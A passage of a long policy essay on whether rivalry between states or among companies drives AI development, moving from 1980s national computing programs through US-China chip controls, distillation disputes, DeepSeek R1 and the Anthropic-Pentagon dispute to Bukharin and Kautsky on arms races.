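In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project, which aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The project alarmed other governments long before it produced results. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European officials left a conference on the project thinking that Japan organized industrial research better than they did and might come to lead the world in computers. Within two years the United States,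 Britain and the European Community had started their own programs.

| | Start | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | about ¥54 billion over 11 years |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 | about $1 billion over 10 years |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million planned over 5 years, about £200 million of it public |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU planned over 5 years, half of it from the Community |

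The Japanese figure comes from the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts it to about $417 million. The ESPRIT figure comes from Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament. The ECU was a forerunner of the euro.

British ministers openly described Alvey as a response to a rival. Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords that Japan was making "a major national initiative" and that Britain had to respond (Hansard, 1983). The opposition complained mainly that the government had taken eight months to decide and was spending too little. When one peer suggested working with the Japanese on some projects, Trefgarne did not rule it out but said the government had no plans to do so.

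The American program came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised gains in national security and economic strength, and set three military goals: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage naval battles.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes how the agency got money for its computing program. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had warned Congress about Japan, and a congressional staff member urged DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to ask for much more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Cooper and his colleagues had visited Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but they still used the threat to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later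 said. DARPA's computer scientists wanted the program mainly because they thought the technology was ready, so some of it might have gone ahead without a Japanese rival.

None of the programs produced a thinking machine. In 1992 The New York Times reported that Japan's project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering its software to anyone who wanted it, even foreigners (article reproduced by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The computer industry had moved in another direction. DARPA turned from machine intelligence to faster computers, where it had more success.

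In *To every thing there is a season*, Georghiou (2018) looks back on an official evaluation of Alvey that he helped write. The program largely met its technical aims, but leading British firms such as GEC and Plessey kept losing ground. The rules required one project to use British hardware, and Georghiou compares this to driving a Trabant instead of a Ferrari.

Governments can therefore start a technology race without good evidence that a rival is close to winning. This race did little harm because it was small and the machines did not work well enough to be dangerous. In 2026, the four American technology companies with the largest building plans will spend as much every day or two as the whole Strategic Computing program cost, adjusted for inflation.

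### What Washington wants to win

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the plan compares AI to the space race and calls winning imperative. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

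According to the US government's own summary, *AI Action Plan*, winning means having the largest AI "ecosystem", which will let a country set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. This contest has no definite end, since a country could have the largest ecosystem for years and then lose its lead. Of the three executive orders that Trump signed that day, one promotes exports of American AI and another speeds up permits for data centers. These two orders help companies build and sell rather than set up a government project to reach AGI first.

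American politicians also use China as a reason not to slow down. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead.

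These statements show that fear of China makes the government less willing to restrain companies, but not that companies hurry because of China. Rivalry between states can therefore keep a commercial race going without having caused it.

### Chips as a weapon and as merchandise

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly on military grounds. These restrictions are plainly rivalry between states, but they directly slow China, which is behind, whereas a research race speeds up both sides.

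Washington has not applied the policy consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Officials who favor such sales argue that the sales keep China dependent on American hardware. Still, a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would have little reason to sell its rival better chips for a share of the revenue.

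The United States tightened its chip controls again in late 2026. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips they could not import by renting them in data centers outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

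The rule could slow Moonshot considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. A slower Chinese competitor would give American companies a longer lead, but safety work would benefit only if they spent the extra time on it.

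### Who pays for the race

In the first section's example, a government paid for most of two companies' data centers, and ending the rivalry between states slowed development most. The US government is far from paying for most of its companies' data centers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in all. Its budget request for 2026 also included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Even that larger sum is less than 2 percent of the $740 billion that four technology companies may spend on capital projects that year.

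If the American government stopped fearing China and canceled all this spending, the companies would lose little of their money. They would lose more if the government withdrew its other help, such as permits, diplomacy and protection from state laws, though that help is hard to put a price on.

Public money matters more in China than in the United States. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI could reach $98 billion that year, with $56 billion coming from the government and $24 billion from the big internet companies. An end to the rivalry between states could therefore slow China more than the United States, though the Chinese government also pays for data centers to promote economic growth.

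### What Beijing wants to win

China's plans are mainly about using AI. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for the AI+ Initiative set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that Chinese policy has been consistent since the 2017 national AI plan, though it has recently widened to include spreading AI through the economy as well as developing it.

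China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is based on recommendations that the Communist Party issued in October 2025. In them, the party called on China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's application in industry. Its list of future industries includes robots with AI but not general AI.

The Chinese term for general AI can mean either AGI or the general-purpose models that companies already sell. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the term in April 2023 when it called for attention to the field and its risks. Because the term is ambiguous, its presence or absence in a Chinese plan isn't enough to show whether Beijing is racing to AGI.

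Gathering the country's best chips in one place would be a better sign of a crash program, but China has spread its computing power widely. A national program begun in 2022 has eight regional hubs and tries to link data centers so that they can share work, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run large data centers of their own. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to build up AI and computing power, a complaint about wasteful local investment that would be odd during a crash program.

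A secret project could also exist, but one large enough to compete at the frontier would need chips and engineers that Chinese companies are short of, and those companies would probably notice.

### Has Beijing changed its mind?

In September 2026, in a sign of change, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political system (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He wanted China to move faster in building a system to manage such risks, but Beijing still rejected American calls to slow AI development.

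The other sign was a draft list of export controls, published on October 16, that covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but doesn't cover foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts anything already public and would give open-source exports simpler licenses. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of these technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

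China now treats some of its AI as a strategic asset to keep at home, much as the United States treats chips. If China made the list stricter, less of its research would reach foreign developers, and a head start would be worth more. But a government can guard a technology without trying to reach a particular goal first, and neither the minister's warning nor the draft sets AGI as a goal.

CERRE thinks the United States has changed more than China. It says the American government has moved away from leaving AI to the market and now wants influence over everything from chips to applications, which brings it closer to the Chinese model. In China, private companies remain largely subordinate to the state's aims.

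### The size of the American lead

Estimates of the American lead vary by several months. The research group Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Asia Society estimated the gap at two to three months for spring 2026. ABC News reports that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones, and often cheaper.

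These estimates compare publicly available models. American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so their actual lead may be longer. The American advantage in advanced chips is also larger, and it matters more as companies use AI to do AI research.

How much the United States has to fear from China depends partly on how Chinese developers are keeping up. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and the technique common. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several reasons.

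If the official is right, China can stay close behind but not overtake, because a developer that catches up has nothing better to copy. A three-month lead might then be fairly secure. If Chinese companies rely mainly on their own research, one good idea could erase that lead. The length of the lead is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be for American companies to slow down.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's belief that stricter controls could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Amodei wants that lead partly to make room for safety work. Chinese officials see the same controls as an attempt to keep China behind permanently.

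### Arms race or innovation race?

*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (*The Dangerous Image of the "AI Arms Race"*) (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) compares 34 policy papers from China, the United States and the European Union with what one would expect in an arms race.

| | In an arms race | In the policy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | One side's gain is the other's loss | Partly this, and partly gains from working together |
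| Contestants | States that each act as a unit | Governments steering networks of companies and researchers |
| Motives | Security | Security, economic growth and status |
| What AI is | A weapon | Mostly a technology for the whole economy |

There were exceptions, such as a Chinese paper that mentions AI weapons called "killer bees." But on the whole Schmid and her co-authors prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race," in which countries compete for technological supremacy while still depending on one another. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary of the longer study, adds that countries rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate. The researchers want politicians to drop the arms-race metaphor because it favors speed over safety and could itself cause escalation. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays,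 also challenges the idea that two superpowers are in a contest only one can win.

In an innovation race, the country that comes second still gets better medicine and higher productivity, so coming first matters less and restraint is easier.

However, the policy papers that Schmid and colleagues quote date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the strictest chip controls. The researchers themselves note closer ties between the American government and industry since 2025. The European papers are also weak evidence about the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. And governments write such papers for the public, as DARPA did in 1983 when it promised both smarter weapons and a stronger economy.

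People who call it an arms race can accept everything in the table, because their case rests on what AI can do. Civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that a military planner has to prepare for military use whatever the other country's policy papers contain. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes AI as becoming a basic source of both economic and military power, which makes secure access to chips, data centers and models a central aim of states. Chatham House (2026) sees growth in AI with both civilian and military uses, and expects AI development to become more fragmented and more closely tied to security. If that is correct, even a purely commercial lead alarms the other side, and the resulting security dilemma drives both countries to race.

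This argument is convincing for some uses of AI and much less so for others. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a collection of journal contributions, describes several overlapping arms races that AI assists, in nuclear deterrence, cyberwarfare and air warfare, and rejects the idea of a single one. A country can fear another's drones or hacking tools without fearing its office software. But the same frontier models increasingly serve all of these purposes, so an agreement could ban a particular weapon and leave the wider competition almost untouched.

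### Does a thaw between governments slow companies?

Beijing's first reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese researchers objected that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation on pacing and restrictions on its chips. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked in comments to the Associated Press what cooperation on safety would look like if China could not get the computing power.

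Even so, the two presidents discussed AI twice that fall. After they met in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said both sides wanted some "joint guardrails," without giving details, and that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control."

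Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. It would extend the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement did not address the pace of AI research, and AI development sped up in the two years that followed.

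There is little sign that the thaw has slowed any company so far. The White House Accord, which American companies signed within days of the September meeting, does not limit how fast they develop AI, and Amodei did not attribute Anthropic's delay in November to the talks.

This is weak evidence that relations between governments don't matter, because the thaw was so limited. China published its draft export controls between the two meetings, and the American rule on remote access took effect in the same month as the second meeting. Neither government offered to slow down or to let the other inspect its data centers. The talks would have done little to reassure a company that had been hurrying because of China.

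A more serious thaw between the United States and China would probably affect companies through domestic law. Johnson's objection to a moratorium depends on China continuing AI development, so it would be much weaker if China verifiably agreed to the same limit. American companies would then slow down because their own government required it, even if they had been racing only each other.

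## How companies and governments push each other to go faster

A government's demands on its AI companies depend partly on what those companies tell it about foreign rivals. American companies point to China when they want contracts, energy, favorable chip rules or lighter regulation. The government in turn uses purchases, trade controls and threats to make companies serve national aims.

### What companies gain by pointing to China

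Transformer traces the argument back to 2017. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI got its first billion from Microsoft instead.

Military suppliers had more success. The head of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies might have won these contracts without the warnings, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

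Companies and investors also cited competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." According to Responsible Statecraft, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has said that when he mentions China, policymakers who favor regulation start talking about beating the Chinese. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it covered models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them.

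In 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." The final plan supported data centers and government use but did not address copyright. The administration already favored much of what OpenAI wanted, so it is hard to tell how much the submission influenced the plan.

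By 2026 the argument about China had reached local disputes over data centers. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a theory that Chinese propaganda partly caused the opposition. A group backed by technology figures had also paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. Most of the article's evidence comes from public statements and other journalists' reports. This evidence shows convincingly that companies used the China argument, but it can't show how often the argument changed an official's mind.

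Companies have also used the rivalry with China to ask for opposite policies, and each company's view of how to win fits its business fairly well. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales so that China falls further behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Lisa Su, the head of its competitor AMD, accepted limits on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

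### The "dangerous fiction" argument

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the story of a race for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West and doesn't match how China talks about AI or develops it. He argues that many of the people who promote the story benefit from it through investment or looser rules. The race to AGI that does exist, he writes, is mostly among American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this argument at length.

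Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could come true. If American leaders say they are racing China to a decisive advantage, Chinese leaders may decide they have to race too. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, though they think some of the story's promoters sincerely believe it.

There is a little direct evidence of this effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told the group that the plan's talk of a race for dominance made things harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. That is only one conversation, but it shows how officials in each country can use the other side's statements against their own advocates of caution.

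### A claim can serve its maker and be true

The companies benefit from the China argument, which is a reason to check it. But their interest doesn't make it false, and parts of it hold up.

Chinese models closed much of the gap with American ones. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI, although their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time Transformer published its article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

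China's leaders also want to catch up. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Anthropic's testimony to the Senate, quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative" in AI. This doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a government can want to lead in AI without racing to AGI, but it weakens any suggestion that American companies invented the rivalry.

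The case for American leadership in AI holds even if Beijing has no plan for AGI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a continuing contest for advantage and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It argues that powerful AI would let the Communist Party automate repression that now needs many people, and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate uncrewed vehicles. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

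Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer. When two countries are almost level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks stricter chip controls and an end to the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a country two years ahead might, for example, spend six months of that time making its AI safe. He prefers chip controls to a faster American program because they widen the lead without using up time for safety work.

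This is a serious argument, but a lead only creates an opportunity for safety work. American companies competing with each other could use all of it to get further ahead. Amodei answers that a law can bind every American company at once. But he also told ChinaTalk that people who oppose safety laws because China would overtake a slower United States were "absolutely correct." On that view, a strict law has to wait until the lead is secure, and nobody has said exactly when that would be.

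Chip controls are supposed to create time for caution, but they can also make the rivalry worse because they may give China more reason to hurry. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs in China, while Chinese developers adapted with models that need less computing power.

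Ó hÉigeartaigh has good reason to doubt that Beijing has been racing to build AGI. The companies are right that capable Chinese competitors exist and that the Chinese government wants them to succeed, but many American speeches treat this as proof that Beijing is racing to AGI.

### The dispute over distillation

If Chinese companies stay close to American ones by copying their models, their progress is weaker evidence of China's own strength. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers for distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

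The government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of deliberate, "industrial-scale" copying. PC Gamer reports that officials planned to share information with American companies and help them respond together. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of trying to steal secrets from American AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. Their advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets,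 intel agencies warn* (2026).

China's embassy in Washington had called the April accusation "pure slander" and, according to TechRadar, stressed that Beijing considers intellectual property important. Reuters reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The commerce ministry did the same after the September advisory.

Distillation is common, and developers often use it on their own models. The American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, so calling the technique normal doesn't answer it. But the evidence for it comes from the companies that lost business and from a government that was already restricting China's access to chips.

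The accusations support both sides of the argument about a race, because they suggest that Chinese companies badly want to reach the frontier but still depend on American models to stay near it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that copied abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

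Whatever the truth, the dispute turned a breach of commercial terms into a question of national security. It also gives American companies more reason for secrecy. Secrecy reduces spillover between companies, which in Gan's model makes a head start more valuable and gives each company more to gain by hurrying. But by lengthening the American lead over China, secrecy could also make a slowdown safer if the American companies agreed on one.

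### DeepSeek's R1, link by link

DeepSeek, a private company funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many commentators compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

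Amodei thought people were overreacting. The cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and R1 roughly fitted that trend. He still used the moment to call for a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits.

Politicians also used R1 to defend their policies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had canceled the order on the day R1 was released, so R1 could only be a justification after the fact.

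| Time after R1's release | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 week | Altman promises to bring forward some OpenAI releases |
| 9 days | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max |
| 11 days | OpenAI releases o3-mini, which it had announced in December |
| 7 weeks | OpenAI cites DeepSeek in its advice to the White House |
| 12 weeks | The United States requires a license for H20 sales to China |
| 25 weeks | The United States agrees to let the sales resume |
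| 26 weeks | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |

The license requirement cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold chips. Nvidia lobbied against it, and in August the US government agreed to allow the sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Amodei said that selling such chips was "mortgaging our future as a country." Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

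R1 also brought DeepSeek closer to the Chinese government. In February Xi included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

The first responses went directly from one company to another. Altman and Alibaba responded within days, before either government had done much. The American government took three months to restrict the H20, then reversed itself three months later. Governments are usually slower than companies, so they could still have had a large effect.

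### When the government is the one in a hurry

In 2026 the China argument started to limit the companies that had promoted it. Fortune (2026) reports that on May 21 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, saying it could get in the way of the American lead over China. The order would have set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. Another possible reason, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), is that several technology executives could not attend.

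Less than two weeks later, an executive order was in place after all. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Fear of China delayed this modest restraint but did not prevent it. Some of governments' own security worries are reasons to slow down.

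In September 2026, however, Trump again cited China when he rejected the much larger slowdown that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported. His allies dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Altman, who now wanted to slow down, had himself cited a Chinese AGI project when asking for money in 2017.

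### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows more direct pressure. Amodei had long favored supplying the American military. Current Affairs, which is critical of Amodei, quotes the argument that democracies can respond to autocratic threats only if they "match and outclass them militarily." But Anthropic's contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

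In a January AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to start using new models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy described moving too slowly as riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, and it required contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions, and Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to comply.

Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic provide Claude on the government's terms. The two threats did not fit together well, since they treated the same model as both a danger and a necessity. Using the Act would have been a strong form of soft nationalization, because Anthropic's owners would have kept their shares but lost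 control over how the military used Claude.

Anthropic did not give in. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, though critics doubted that the wording was as strict. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand while it considered the case.

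This dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI, so it is only indirect evidence about the speed of research. The Pentagon based its position on its authority over military operations as well as on foreign competition. But rivalry among companies clearly helped the government, which could risk punishing Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI also wanted its business. Losing the $200 million contract threatened Anthropic less than the label did, because the label could frighten away commercial customers.

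### Can anyone isolate a main engine?

When two rivalries strengthen each other, there is no single correct way to divide the blame between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would advance at a speed of 1 without either rivalry, 2 with only company rivalry, 1.5 with only state rivalry, and 4 with both. Ending company rivalry would then remove 83 percent of the speed the two rivalries add together, and ending state rivalry instead would remove 67 percent. These figures add up to 150 percent because each rivalry strengthens the other.

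It still makes sense to ask which rivalry would slow AI more if it ended. In this example, it is the rivalry among companies. The real figures are unknown, but the American evidence suggests the same. Companies responded to R1 before their government did, and most of their money comes from customers and investors. Rivalry with China seems to matter more because it hinders agreement on a common rule than because it directly makes companies hurry. The answer could be different in China, where the state pays for more of the computing power.

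The example also leaves out what happens later. If American companies stopped racing each other, China might close the gap, and Washington might then push them to speed up again. If the two governments ended their rivalry, companies would lose one of their best arguments against regulation, but they would still compete with each other.

Public ownership would not necessarily end the lobbying. Before 1914, critics similarly complained that private arms makers profited from the fears they spread. But DARPA, a public agency with no shareholders, cited competition from Japan to get money for its computing program in 1983. The managers of a national AI project would also need a budget, and China would be an obvious reason to ask for a larger one.

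## Capitalism or the system of states: the older argument about arms races

During the First World War, Marxists argued about whether capitalism forces countries to arm against one another. If it does, countries that abolish private companies should be able to stop arming against one another. Several countries later abolished them, so we can partly test the claim against what those countries did.

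### Bukharin: less competition at home, more abroad

In *Imperialism and World Economy*, written in 1915, Nikolai Bukharin made an early and forceful case that merging a country's companies worsens its rivalry with other countries. He was a Russian revolutionary who later helped lead the Soviet Union.

Bukharin begins with many small firms that compete mainly within their own country, usually by cutting prices. Large firms absorb small ones until a few trusts, or giant combined companies, dominate each industry. The trusts, he writes, fight by rougher methods. They charge high prices at home to subsidize low prices abroad, and cut rivals off from raw materials and credit. Some American trusts hired gangs to blow up competitors' oil pipelines.

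Eventually a country's banks, trusts and government grow together into what Bukharin calls a "state capitalist trust." Little competition remains inside the country, but these national trusts fight each other over the world market and can use tariffs, loans and finally armies. Bukharin concludes that capitalism "let loose all the devils of a world scuffle" by ending competition at home.

Bukharin expected this contest to be more violent than the old one because the prize and the weapons are larger. Where a company can take over another company, a state can seize a whole country, as Germany had just seized Belgium. When one state improves its army, all the others have to respond. He thought it shallow to blame wars on arms makers, because he believed economic conflict creates the demand for arms.

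Bukharin thought state ownership would not help, because he saw no difference in principle between a private monopoly and one that a capitalist state owns. The same class collects the income either way. He also noticed that rivalry between states produces state control, since war favors countries that put their industry under state direction, and that this control then sharpens the rivalry.

So if capitalist states owned all the contestants, Bukharin would expect a fiercer race. He thought only a planned economy under the workers could end it. Ten years later, as a Soviet leader, he again argued in *Contradictions of Imperialist Capitalism* (1925) that ending free competition within countries intensifies competition between them.

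In the contest model of national mergers, total effort falls unless states want the prize much more than the companies did. Bukharin in effect assumed that states would always want it that much more.

### Kautsky: a cartel of great powers

Karl Kautsky, the best-known theorist of the German Social Democrats, thought capitalist countries might end their arms race without giving up capitalism. He published this forecast in *Ultra-imperialism* (1914), six weeks after the First World War began, though New Left Review notes that he had reached it in the months before.

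Kautsky argued that industry grows faster than farming, so industrial countries constantly need new agricultural regions to supply food and raw materials and to buy their goods. Capitalists could not do without access to these regions, but they could get it in more than one way. Britain had relied on free trade until its competitors put up tariffs and began dividing the remaining territories among themselves. This scramble for territory led to the arms race, which Kautsky thought hurt every capitalist except some arms makers.

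Kautsky concluded from falling bond prices that spending on arms and colonies was using up money that industry needed. Between 1905 and the middle of 1914, the price of German government bonds that paid 3 marks a year fell from 89 to 77, which means lenders were demanding about 3.9 percent interest instead of 3.4. French bonds fell from 99 to 83.

When competition becomes ruinous, companies often form a cartel, an agreement to fix prices or share out markets. Kautsky thought the great powers might do the same after the war and form "a federation of the strongest, who renounce their arms race." He called this ultra-imperialism and did not welcome it, because the powers would go on exploiting poorer countries together. He wrote in April 1915, in a passage that Lenin quoted, that such a phase was conceivable but that it was too early to say whether it could be achieved.

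Bukharin replied that a cartel lasts only among equals:

- A state that is stronger than its rivals expects to win, so it gains more by fighting on than by making a deal.
- States that are equal today may still refuse a deal if one of them expects to be stronger tomorrow.
- No state can be sure that its rivals are keeping the agreement. Cartels within a single country often collapsed when the market changed.
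- A larger union would only move the contest. A united Europe would arm against America and Asia.

He also thought Kautsky overestimated what war cost the capitalists, because workers paid most of the taxes.

These are good objections, but most of them have little to do with capitalism. Two states that owned all their industry could also be unequal, expect the balance to shift, or suspect each other of cheating. Bukharin's case against Kautsky therefore weakens his own hope that socialism would bring peace, unless the socialist countries also came under one authority.

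Kautsky did not discuss a race in which states owned every contestant. By his reasoning, such states would stop racing if they thought it did them more harm than good and could trust one another to keep an agreement. Stopping might be slightly easier for them than for capitalist states, because no private arms makers would profit from continuing.

The next thirty years brought a second world war, but Jacobin's *Kautsky Was Wrong. Then He Was Right* (2026) argues that the post-war order looked much like Kautsky's forecast. After 1945 the United States, Western Europe and Japan stopped arming against one another, although they still competed for markets. This is strong evidence against Bukharin's claim that advanced capitalist countries must fight over the world. It is weaker evidence for Kautsky's cartel, because the United States was far stronger than its partners and they all feared the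 Soviet Union. They also kept arming against the Soviet Union, which had no private capitalists.

### Cliff: the Soviet Union as one large firm

Anyone who blames arms races on capitalism has to explain why the Soviet Union took part in one. Tony Cliff, a Marxist living in Britain, answered in *The Nature of Stalinist Russia* (1948) that the Soviet Union was itself capitalist. He reached this conclusion by looking first at the country's economy alone and then at its place in the world.

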